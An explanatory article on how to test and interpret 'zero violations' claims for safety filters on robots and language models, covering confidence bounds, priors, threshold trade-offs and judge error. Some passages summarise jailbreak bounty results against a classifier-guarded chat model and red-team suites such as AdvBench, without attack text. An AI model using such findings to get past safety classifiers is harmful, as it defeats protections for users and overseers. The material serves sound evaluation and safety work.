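# Zero-violation claims for safety filters and how to check them

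## What a zero-violation claim asserts

A safety filter checks what another system is about to do and blocks or replaces any action or output that counts as unsafe. Engineers use such filters with pilots, robot controllers, reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward) and language models. Filters are attractive because engineers don't have to prove the main system safe, which is usually infeasible for a large neural network. A simpler part only has to catch the dangerous cases. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the diving aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

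Researchers and vendors often summarize a safety filter's performance as "zero violations". This claim may be a count, a statistical estimate or a theorem, and different evidence would disprove each.

### Terms and two running cases

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator with a headset steers a robot towards the switches of an electrical panel. A safety filter passes the operator's commands unchanged while the robot's tool approaches the target switch, and alters them when the tool nears a neighbouring switch that it must not touch.

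The other case is a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a chat model guarded by classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into harmful and harmless. The classifiers read the user's prompt and the chat model's reply as it is generated, and stop exchanges that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

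| Term | Meaning | Robot at the panel | Classifier on a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written rule that sets out which states, actions or outputs count as unsafe | The tool must not touch or work the wrong switch | The model must not give out certain weapons knowledge |
| Violation | An event that breaks the specification although the filter was running | The wrong switch flips | A harmful answer reaches the user |
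| Trial | The unit in which testers count | One attempt at the panel | One request, or one whole attack campaign |
| Violation rate | Violations per trial, for the whole filtered system | Wrong actuations per attempt | Harmful answers per request |
| Miss rate | Share of truly unsafe cases that the filter lets through | Dangerous commands passed on | Harmful exchanges passed on |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe cases that the filter blocks | Harmless commands altered | Harmless exchanges refused |
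| Judge | The person, program or model that decides afterwards whether a violation occurred | An observer who checks the switches | A model that grades answers |

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate have different denominators. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for classifiers of this kind, defines the miss rate as the share of unsafe items labelled safe, and the false-alarm rate as the share of safe items labelled unsafe. Neither rate can be calculated from the other, and a test set without unsafe items can't be used to measure the miss rate.

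A filter must also treat some states as unsafe that the specification does not forbid. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a robot's specification as a failure set, the states the robot must never enter. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. A filter has to intervene earlier, while the car can still avoid a crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea to conversation, with a filter that would amend an assistant's instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user has done anything dangerous.

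The meaning of a zero-violation claim depends heavily on what the specification counts as a violation. In a bounty programme, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a two-stage version of their classifier with 569,000 queries. The attackers found five "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got more than five target questions answered, each with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. They found no "universal" jailbreak, an attack that answers every target question in about the detail of an unguarded model. The same test therefore supports a zero-violation claim only under the second definition. A footnote adds that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme's zero would have been wrong as a forecast.

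What counts as a trial matters as much. Five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries is a rate of about 0.009 per thousand, but most of those queries were steps toward finding a vulnerability, which took 33 hours on average. Estimating how likely a determined attacker is to succeed requires dividing by the number of campaigns instead.

A zero-violation claim also depends on the judge, whose role is easy to overlook because a violation the judge misses is counted as a clean trial. Wu and colleagues set their safety labels by majority vote of three language models and used human annotators only where no model in the majority could support its label with a verifiable quotation. In *R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for automated sales agents, a run counts as a safe success only if it has zero hard violations. The violation detector limits the main score for most of the configurations tested there, and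 errors in the software that extracts meaning from the conversation carry over into the largest class of findings.

### Four statements behind one phrase

You can quickly find out what a zero-violation claim asserts by asking how the claim would be affected if the system failed once tomorrow.

Often the claim is only that testers saw no violation in *n* trials. At the electrical panel, *n* was 12. The robot never operated or accidentally touched the wrong switch, and in 11 of the 12 attempts, approaching that switch triggered an automatic return. The claim would still be true if the robot operated the wrong switch on a thirteenth attempt, because it covers only the first 12. An error in the record could refute it, such as a contact that the judge overlooked or a failed attempt that somebody left out. The claim also gives little assurance about future trials. *Instance-Dependent Regret for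 CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that a perfectly constant sample can come from a process whose average cost is above the safety threshold. Any sound rule for certifying safety from a sample must therefore keep a margin, even when the data show no variation.

A stronger claim puts the violation rate below a bound at a stated confidence, such as fewer than one violation per 1,000 episodes at 95%. The 95% means that a tester who used the method repeatedly would state too low a bound at most one time in 20. A single later failure is compatible with the claim, but twelve failures in 3,000 new episodes would be strong evidence against it, because a rate below the bound would produce fewer than three on average. A critic can also challenge the claim by showing that the trials did not resemble the conditions of use. For example, a bound from ordinary traffic does not cover people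 who are trying to break the filter.

Some claims rest on a proof that the probability of a violation stays below a number. Hsu and colleagues write the condition as

P(x_k ∉ F for all k ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x_k is the state of the system at step k, F the failure set and δ the probability of failure that the designer accepts. They point out that with δ above zero failures can happen even when every modelling assumption holds. The phrase "zero violation" can hide this. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "Zero Constraint Violation" in its subtitle, and the theorem behind it delivers zero with probability at least 1 − δ, so that up to a share δ of training runs may include an unsafe policy. A single violation does not refute such a claim. An error in the proof does, and so do violations at a frequency clearly above δ; a false assumption leaves the theorem standing but takes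 away its application to the system at hand.

The reader must also check what period a proved probability covers. A robot that takes ten control steps a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the proved limit is a one-in-a-million chance of violation per step, and the robot runs right at that limit with independent steps, the chance of at least one violation in that hour is about 3.5%. Over unlimited time, any event with a fixed small chance per step becomes certain. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that designers of probabilistic filters often fix a finite horizon for this reason, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

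The strongest claim is that a violation is impossible under listed assumptions. In the notation of Hsu and colleagues, x_k stays outside F at every step and for every sequence of disturbances within a fixed set D. A single failure would show that the proof has a gap, that the software does not do what the proof describes, or that an assumption was false. If an assumption was false, the theorem still holds, but the claim about the actual machine is wrong. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that the chance of losing control of a critical event falls to zero only if engineers know the possible disturbances, states and inputs completely and measure them accurately. They add that in real systems the filter can only reduce that chance.

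### From misses to violations

The violation rate of a filtered system depends on the filter and on what reaches it:

violation rate = share of cases that would be unsafe without the filter × miss rate

If a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day and 0.1% are harmful, it receives 1,000 harmful requests a day. A filter that misses 1% of these lets ten through, which results in ten violations a day if the unguarded model would answer every harmful request. A vendor could truthfully say that this filter stops 99% of harmful requests, or make it sound far better by saying that 99.999% of all requests pass without a violation.

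That second figure is good largely because users rarely ask for anything harmful. If a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from this traffic, there is about a 37% chance that none of them is harmful. A filter that never blocks anything would therefore record zero violations in more than a third of such tests. Testers can address this by raising the share of unsafe cases. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tested a wheeled robot under a standing command to drive straight ahead at 0.75 metres per second, whatever was in the way, so the filter had to brake for people crossing and steer round obstacles. A run without violations under that command is better evidence about the miss rate than one in which a careful driver controls the robot.

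The share of harmful requests in traffic can also change after release. If it rises from 0.1% to 1%, the same filter lets 100 harmful requests through each day. The miss rate can change too, because attackers look for requests that the filter fails to catch.

Hess and colleagues draw on functional safety standards to express risk as the product of four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, how likely it is to lead to a critical event, how likely the system is to fail to control that event, and how likely severe harm is if it does fail. A safety filter mainly affects the third factor.

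The short relation assumes that an intervention always prevents the violation and never causes one. This is mostly reasonable for a refused chat request, but it can be badly wrong for a moving machine. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), which ran 50 trials per setting, 46% of trials ended in a violation without a filter, 2% with one learned filter, and 22% with another built the same way. The paper attributes the 22% to a filter that was too cautious and switched to its backup controller too often, so fewer alarms might have made it safer. The ratio of 22 to 46 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous cases the filter missed. A correction can also be too small. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), corrections that stayed close to the robot's original command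 left considerably more hazard than a retreat did, because they kept the load near the danger zone. For such machines, the relation needs a separate term for violations that happen despite an intervention or because of one.

### The filter that blocks everything

If the chat filter refuses every request, its miss rate and violation rate are both zero. The claim then holds on all four readings, and the proof takes one line. Hsu and colleagues make the same point about robots, noting that a robot avoids every failure state if nobody turns it on. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic.

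A zero therefore means little without the false-alarm rate or some measure of how much of its task the system still completes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the predecessor of the system above added refusals in 19 of 5,000 conversations sampled from real use, or 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for the newer system. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so these figures are close to false-alarm rates. For the service with a million requests a day, they mean roughly 3,800 and 500 harmless requests refused daily. A developer can usually lower the miss rate by moving the threshold at which the classifier flags a text, but the filter then refuses more requests. Cunningham and colleagues set two designs to refuse the same share of a public collection of real conversations, 0.1%, before comparing them under attack. Otherwise, a stricter setting could have been mistaken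 for a better design.

The false-alarm rate is harder to measure with robots. The filter at the electrical panel changed 8.45% of the operator's commands in one arrangement of the switches and 26.78% in another, but many of those changes were presumably right, and the tool also spent different amounts of time near the boundary in the two arrangements. It is more informative that the operator worked the correct switch before steering for the wrong one in each of the 12 attempts, because a filter that froze the robot would have failed all 12. Besides taking up time, interventions can push a learned robot policy away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations, according to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026).

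How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the setting. The developers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who expected that a single false fly-up, a sudden climb with no ground in the way, would lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. They reverse the priorities for lift doors, because failing to detect a person is the serious error, while a passenger delayed by a false alarm can take the stairs.

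## What zero observed failures prove

The robot at the electrical panel never operated the wrong switch in 12 attempts. This makes a very high violation rate implausible, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. A robot that fails one time in ten would still complete 12 attempts without a failure about 28% of the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system breaks its specification with the same probability p in every trial, and no trial influences another. A single trial is then clean with probability 1 − p, and all n trials are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

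(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 12 attempts and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the robot's failure rate is 22.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. Twelve clean attempts are therefore compatible with a robot that operates the wrong switch more than once in every five attempts.

A simpler formula follows from taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. It is slightly too high for small tests (25% instead of 22.1% for the robot) and nearly exact from about 30 trials upwards. Medical statisticians have used it for decades. The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand formalized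 it in a 1983 article titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

The 3 in the 3/n bound is for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level, and at 99% the numerator becomes 4.6. Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n. For 520 trials without a failure, the one-sided bound is 0.57% and the two-sided bound is 0.71%, so anyone comparing two bounds should check that they are the same kind.

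The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. If one filter has no failures in 100 trials and another has none in 10,000, their bounds are 3% and 0.03%. The first filter's bound is higher because it was tested less, and the results don't suggest that it is worse. The same drug-safety review points out that when regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, the assigned frequency can be higher than the true one.

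The bound covers only the violations that the judge notices. If the judge notices half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 6/n. For similar reasons, when a drug is reported to have caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients took part and for how long.

### One, two or three failures

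Few long tests stay perfectly clean. The exact method for any number of failures is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. For k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. When k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which gives the equation above.

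| Failures | Bound after 12 trials | Bound after 1,000 trials | Rule for large n | Trials needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1% | 0.30% | 3.0/n | 2,995 |
| 1 | 33.9% | 0.47% | 4.7/n | 4,742 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 0.63% | 6.3/n | 6,294 |
| 3 | 52.7% | 0.77% | 7.8/n | 7,752 |

A tester who sees one failure can still make the same claim, but needs about 58% more trials. The tester has to decide how many failures to allow before the test starts. If a tester plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and carries on to 4,742 in the hope of seeing no more, the system gets two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

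Introductory courses teach a different interval, the normal approximation. It takes the observed share of failures, p̂, and adds and subtracts a margin:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

When p̂ is zero, the margin is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the tester ran five trials or five million. This happens because the formula estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample, and a sample with no failures has none. A report that gives "0% ± 0%" has therefore used the wrong formula. The formula is still unreliable with one failure in 1,000 trials, where the one-sided version gives an upper limit of 0.26%, lower than the exact bound for no failures in the same number of trials.

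### How many clean trials a claim needs

Solving the first equation for n gives the number of failure-free trials that a claim requires. The last column assumes that each trial takes five minutes and that testing runs around the clock.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 days |
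| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 46,050 | 104 days |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 | 460,515 | 2.8 years |

Kaur (2026) arrives at the same figures at 95% confidence in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the laboratory of the security company APIsec. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Zero failures on it gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.14%, or one in 701, so none of the eight can support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. All of these bounds hold only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use.

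Supporting a claimed failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. For a text classifier, the extra trials are partly a matter of computing time, since a program can send hundreds of thousands of prompts. In a robot test, somebody has to reset the panel after each attempt.

### An advertised rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. The company advertised it with a claim of the same form, although the software is not a safety filter. The Texas Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) quotes a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement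 with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) also quotes "<.001%", the same rate as a percentage. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the percentage was for "critical" hallucinations and the fraction for "severe" ones.

If one summary counts as one trial, the claim needs 299,572 checked summaries without a severe hallucination. Pieces Technologies had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare, and at the advertised limit about 54 of these would contain a severe hallucination. But a summary counts as a trial only once somebody has compared it with the patient's record. At five minutes each, 300,000 comparisons take about 25,000 hours, and reviewers who overlook half of the severe errors would have to do twice as many. A million checked summaries without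 a severe error would have put the bound at three in a million, but when Pieces announced its first million summaries, its chief executive still spoke of a severe hallucination rate that the company was "on track to achieve".

The press release doesn't state how many summaries Pieces checked or how it defined "severe", and nobody can calculate a bound without those facts. The attorney general's office concluded that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate correctly. It also said the press release misrepresented the agreement, which imposed no financial penalty. The case therefore doesn't establish the true rate.

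The terms of the agreement are more useful to a reader of such claims. According to WilmerHale's summary, for five years Pieces must give the definition and calculation method alongside any metric it advertises, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. The state and the company filed the agreement for court approval in late August 2024, and the duties run through 2029, according to Rangel (2024) in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*. A hospital could use the definition and method to apply the rule of three if the method includes the number of cases checked.

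That number is often missing elsewhere too. Kaur looked through nine public documents from developers of leading AI models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

### How often a flawed system passes

A buyer may want to know how likely a flawed system is to pass the test. This probability, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability, is again (1 − p)^n, where p is now an assumed true failure rate. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000, it passes all 520 with probability 0.999^520 = 59.4%. On StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts, the same model would pass 73.1% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of a clean run on AdvBench is only 0.5%, so the test is much better at catching common failures than rare ones.

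The 59.4% figure is the chance that a model with a rate of 0.1% passes, not the chance that a model that passed has that rate. To get from the first to the second, a reader needs to compare how well different rates predict the result. The likelihood ratio does this by dividing the chance of the result under a higher rate by its chance under a lower one. A ratio near 1 means the result does little to distinguish the two rates.

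Kaur compares each failure rate with half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A clean run of 520 prompts is (0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. Someone who thought both rates equally likely beforehand would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. A single failure in the 520 prompts is 1.54 times as likely at the higher rate, and would instead raise that probability from 50% to 61%.

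| Higher rate, compared with half of it | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Ratio after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In a test of 520 prompts, zero failures and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a failure rate of about 0.133%. Zero failures is the stronger evidence at higher rates and the weaker at lower ones, and at 0.01% it provides almost no evidence. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so for 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

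Kaur's summary that a test with no failures can outweigh "a single reproduced failure" needs care, because it compares the strength of the evidence but leaves out its direction. At 1%, both ratios are below 1, so even one failure favours the lower rate, since a model with a 1% failure rate should have failed about five times. Kaur later notes that one failure starts to favour the lower rate at about 0.27%. The result doesn't entitle a developer to dismiss a failure just because the rest of the test went well.

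The comparison also changes if the lower rate is zero, as many zero-violation claims suggest. A perfect filter would always pass all 520 prompts, so the likelihood ratio for a filter with a 0.1% violation rate against a perfect one is 0.594. A reader who began with even odds would still give the flawed filter a 37% probability after 520 prompts without a violation. A single genuine violation would prove that the filter is not perfect.

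The strength of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the system is safe. The clean run must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from 0.5% takes 915 clean prompts, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204. If testing is limited to 100,000 trials, a clean run can't even double the odds when comparing a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 with half that rate. Kaur calls this an impossibility, but it depends on the limit, which is an assumption about budgets.

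A better attack can also provide as much evidence as many prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the system under test, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and a fixed set of prompts would need roughly 4,400 clean results to match that at a rate of 0.1%. But if the same campaign also broke 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio would be only 0.67. These percentages are invented. To obtain real ones, testers have to run the campaign against a system they know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the results of doing so.

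Comparing two filters' failure rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one filter's rate. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test can therefore be large enough to show that a new filter's failure rate is below 1% but too small to show that the filter is safer than the old one.

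### What the prior contributes

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for the failure rate itself, but it requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Roughly speaking, a counts imaginary earlier failures and b imaginary clean trials. Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean trials, gives the updated distribution:

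Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n), with mean a/(a + b + n)

The clean trials raise only the second number. The first, a, keeps the value the analyst chose for the prior, so after a long clean run the estimated rate is almost proportional to that choice. If one analyst chooses a = 1 and another chooses a = 0.5, their estimates will differ by a factor of about two after any number of clean trials.

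The table shows upper limits on the failure rate under four priors, all calculated from the same 520 trials with no observed failures. Under each prior, the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit shown.

| Prior | Opinion before the test | Limit before | Limit after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | All rates equally plausible | 95% | 0.57% | 0.19% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | More weight on rates near 0% and 100% | 99.4% | 0.37% | 0.10% |
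| Beta(10, 990) | About 1%, with some confidence | 1.57% | 1.03% | 0.66% |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | About 0.01% | 0.030% | 0.028% | 0.0095% |

With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), the limit is almost the same as the one from the rule of three. The two informed priors give limits that differ by a factor of about 36 on the same data. In the last row, the test has almost no effect on the limit, so a vendor who starts with that prior and reports a limit of 0.028% is mostly reporting what they believed before the test. Some textbooks use a prior with a = 0 and b = 0 to express complete ignorance, but after a test with no failures it puts all the probability at zero, much as the normal approximation does, and gives no usable limit.

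Under the flat prior, after n clean trials, the chance that the next m are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the robot with 12 clean attempts, the chance of another 12 is 13/25, or 52%. The result is similar for any length of test, so the chance of at least one failure in the next equally long run is nearly one half.

No Beta prior gives a positive probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. An analyst who thinks a filter may be perfect has to add that possibility separately, and the answer then depends heavily on the failure rates assumed for an imperfect filter. If the analyst starts with an even chance that the filter is perfect, 520 clean trials raise that probability to 99.8% when an imperfect filter is equally likely to have any rate between 0% and 100%, but only to 63% when an imperfect filter would have a rate of 0.1%. The first figure is higher because it comes from comparing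 the filter mainly with filters so bad that a dozen trials would have exposed them. For a serious product, the second comparison is closer to the real question.

A prior based on tests of an earlier version can be reasonable if the new version has not changed in ways that matter. The analyst should then publish the prior with the result and show the result under a more sceptical prior.

### Setting the tolerance beforehand

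Any test with no observed failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and a developer who sees this bound before setting a tolerance can always choose one that the bound meets. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, avoided this by fixing the tolerance before the main run. They studied how often a program that searches for faulty components in a simulated decision system would report a fault in a healthy one. They required the 95% upper bound on this rate to be no more than 20%.

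The system had 24 components, but only 20 produced enough data for a fair comparison. None of the 20 set off a false report, so the bound was 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%, and the rule was met. Zhu and Chang left out the other four components because the program had declined to give a verdict on them. Counting those four as clean would have lowered the bound to 11.7% without any further evidence. They also used the component as the unit of the main claim. Counting the 54 combinations of component and operating condition gave a bound of 5.4%, but they presented that figure only as description, and many of the combinations share a component.

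A single false report among the 20 components would have failed the test by raising the bound to 21.6%, above the 20% tolerance. Even with no false reports, the test needed at least 14 components to pass, so the robot's 12 clean attempts, with their bound of 22.1%, would not have met the same standard. The bound of 13.9% is still loose, since it allows a false report on about one healthy component in seven. Zhu and Chang describe 20% as a tolerance for this one experiment and make no claim about other components or conditions.

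Fixing the tolerance does not help if the developer can repeat the test until a batch shows no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 1% will show no failures in a batch of 299 trials about 5% of the time. Over ten batches, the chance of at least one with no failures rises to about 40%. A developer who reports a batch with no failures therefore needs to report every other batch they ran on the same system.

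## Measuring what the filter misses

Ordinary traffic contains few unsafe cases, so testers measuring the miss rate have to collect cases they already know are unsafe. They keep the filter's settings fixed, run it on those cases, count how many it lets through, and report the miss rate with a confidence interval.

Chen (2026) ran such a test on COGNIT-Guard, a filter that reads Chinese prompts before they reach a chat model. The filter has to separate prompts that break the rules from legitimate legal questions that contain the same alarming words. Two annotators labelled each prompt, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Chen removed 28 unsafe prompts that appeared in both the training and the test data, which left 369 unsafe and 238 harmless prompts.

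The filter let through 6 of the 369 unsafe prompts, a miss rate of 1.63%. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact two-sided 95% interval of about 0.6% to 3.5%, and a one-sided upper bound of 3.2%. Dividing the six misses by all 607 prompts would understate the miss rate, giving 1.0%.

The interval holds only for prompts like those in the test. Chen also ran the filter on 2,100 questions from SafetyBench, a public collection of multiple-choice safety questions, of which 694 counted as unsafe. Chen's figures for accuracy and false alarms imply that the filter missed 527 of the 694, or 76%. A second version, also trained on 458 more general examples, missed one of the 369 unsafe prompts in the first test but 455 of the 694 in SafetyBench, or 66%. Multiple-choice questions may be a poor fit for a prompt filter, but 76% is far outside the interval of 0.6% to 3.5%.

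Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. The two versions answered 57% and 65% of the SafetyBench questions correctly. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the questions were safe.

### Both error rates at one setting

A classifier usually scores each text and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose harmless texts score 0 on average and unsafe texts score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error rates then depend on the threshold as follows.

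| Threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Unsafe texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| 1.04 | 15% | 17% |

All four rows describe the same filter. If a vendor quoted the false-alarm rate from the top row and the miss rate from the bottom row, both numbers would be correct, but the filter does not achieve them at the same time.

Designers often choose the threshold from harmless cases alone. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, did this for a filter that checks the actions of agents, programs that use a language model to operate software tools. This controls the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, which they had to measure separately. The filter stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of long unsafe benchmark runs. In a test with a live agent, they report a safety rate of 72.92%. The two tests measured different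 things, so the gap may not be entirely due to the live setting, but a buyer shouldn't quote the first figure without the second.

COGNIT-Guard uses a different kind of threshold, which sets how confident a fast model must be to decide a case itself rather than pass it to a larger model. The 1.63% miss rate is for the larger model working alone. Chen also reports results for several confidence thresholds on a test set that still includes the 28 duplicated prompts, and readers can calculate the number of misses at each threshold from the accuracy.

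| Confidence the fast model needs | Prompts sent to the larger model | Misses among 397 unsafe | False alarms among 238 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 6 (1.5%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 9 (2.3%) | 0 |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 9 (2.3%) | 0 |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 11 (2.8%) | 6 (2.5%) |
| 0.50 | 0% | 12 (3.0%) | 6 (2.5%) |

At settings of 0.80 and 0.90, the filter raises no false alarms, but it misses 50% more harmful prompts than the larger model does alone. For deployment, Chen chose 0.70, where both error rates are higher. A live test at that setting produced no false alarms, but it included only 48 harmless prompts. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.5%, a test of that size would still show none about 29% of the time.

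A filter that flags nothing never raises a false alarm, so when a filter's false-alarm rate is exactly zero, the reader should check whether it flagged anything at all. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 filters on more than 100,000 texts from eight fields, including finance, law and programming. It reports recall, the share of unsafe texts that a filter flags, which is 100% minus the miss rate. OpenAI's TextMod API had a recall of 0.00% in finance, law and programming, and also on texts that break the EU's AI Act or its data protection regulation. Google's ShieldGemma 2B had the same recall in four of those five areas.

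This is partly because the specifications differ. As Wu and colleagues note, Google designed ShieldGemma to detect sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, so a request for help with insider trading may fall outside its task. On Wu and colleagues' own benchmark, however, ShieldGemma models flagged safe texts far more often than they missed unsafe ones. A miss rate should therefore be reported with the test set, the specification and the threshold.

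Recall can also mislead on its own. In a test by Kang and colleagues, the smallest Llama Guard 3 model, from Meta, caught 51.9% of the texts that break the AI Act, while the newer Llama Guard 4 caught 3.8%. But the test was built from pairs of safe and unsafe texts, and with equal numbers of each, the Llama Guard 3 model's scores imply that it also flagged about 54% of the safe texts, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

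On average across all the filters, 70.1% of the social media texts flagged were unsafe, but the filters caught only 47.9% of the unsafe texts. A filter with these values would miss 52% of unsafe texts and flag about 20% of safe ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that filters tend to trade more misses for fewer false alarms. The 20% can't be used to predict the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because a language model wrote each safe text by changing an unsafe one as little as possible.

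### Correcting for the judge's errors

All these rates depend on labels, and the people or models that assign the labels make mistakes. Chen's two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Given the test's mix of unsafe and harmless prompts, this means they disagreed on about 4% of the prompts, and the senior reviewer settled those cases. If 1% of the unsafe labels were still wrong, about four prompts would be mislabeled, enough to account for most of the six misses.

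Two rates describe the errors of a judge. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real violations that it reports, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of clean trials that it correctly passes. If the true violation rate is θ, the judge reports violations at the rate

p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

The first term covers the real violations that the judge catches, and the second covers its false reports. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ to obtain the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978:

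θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge catches 80% of violations and never makes a false report, then q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 1, and the formula reduces to θ = p/0.8 = 1.25p. Every estimate and bound is therefore 1.25 times as large. If the judge reports no violations in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.37% instead of 0.30%.

The tester also has to estimate the 80%. If the judge caught 80 of 100 known violations, its true sensitivity could be as low as 71%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two estimates. The bound on reported violations then rises to 0.37%, and dividing by 0.71 gives a bound of 0.52% on actual violations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the general case and a way to shorten it by choosing which cases with known labels to use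 for calibration.

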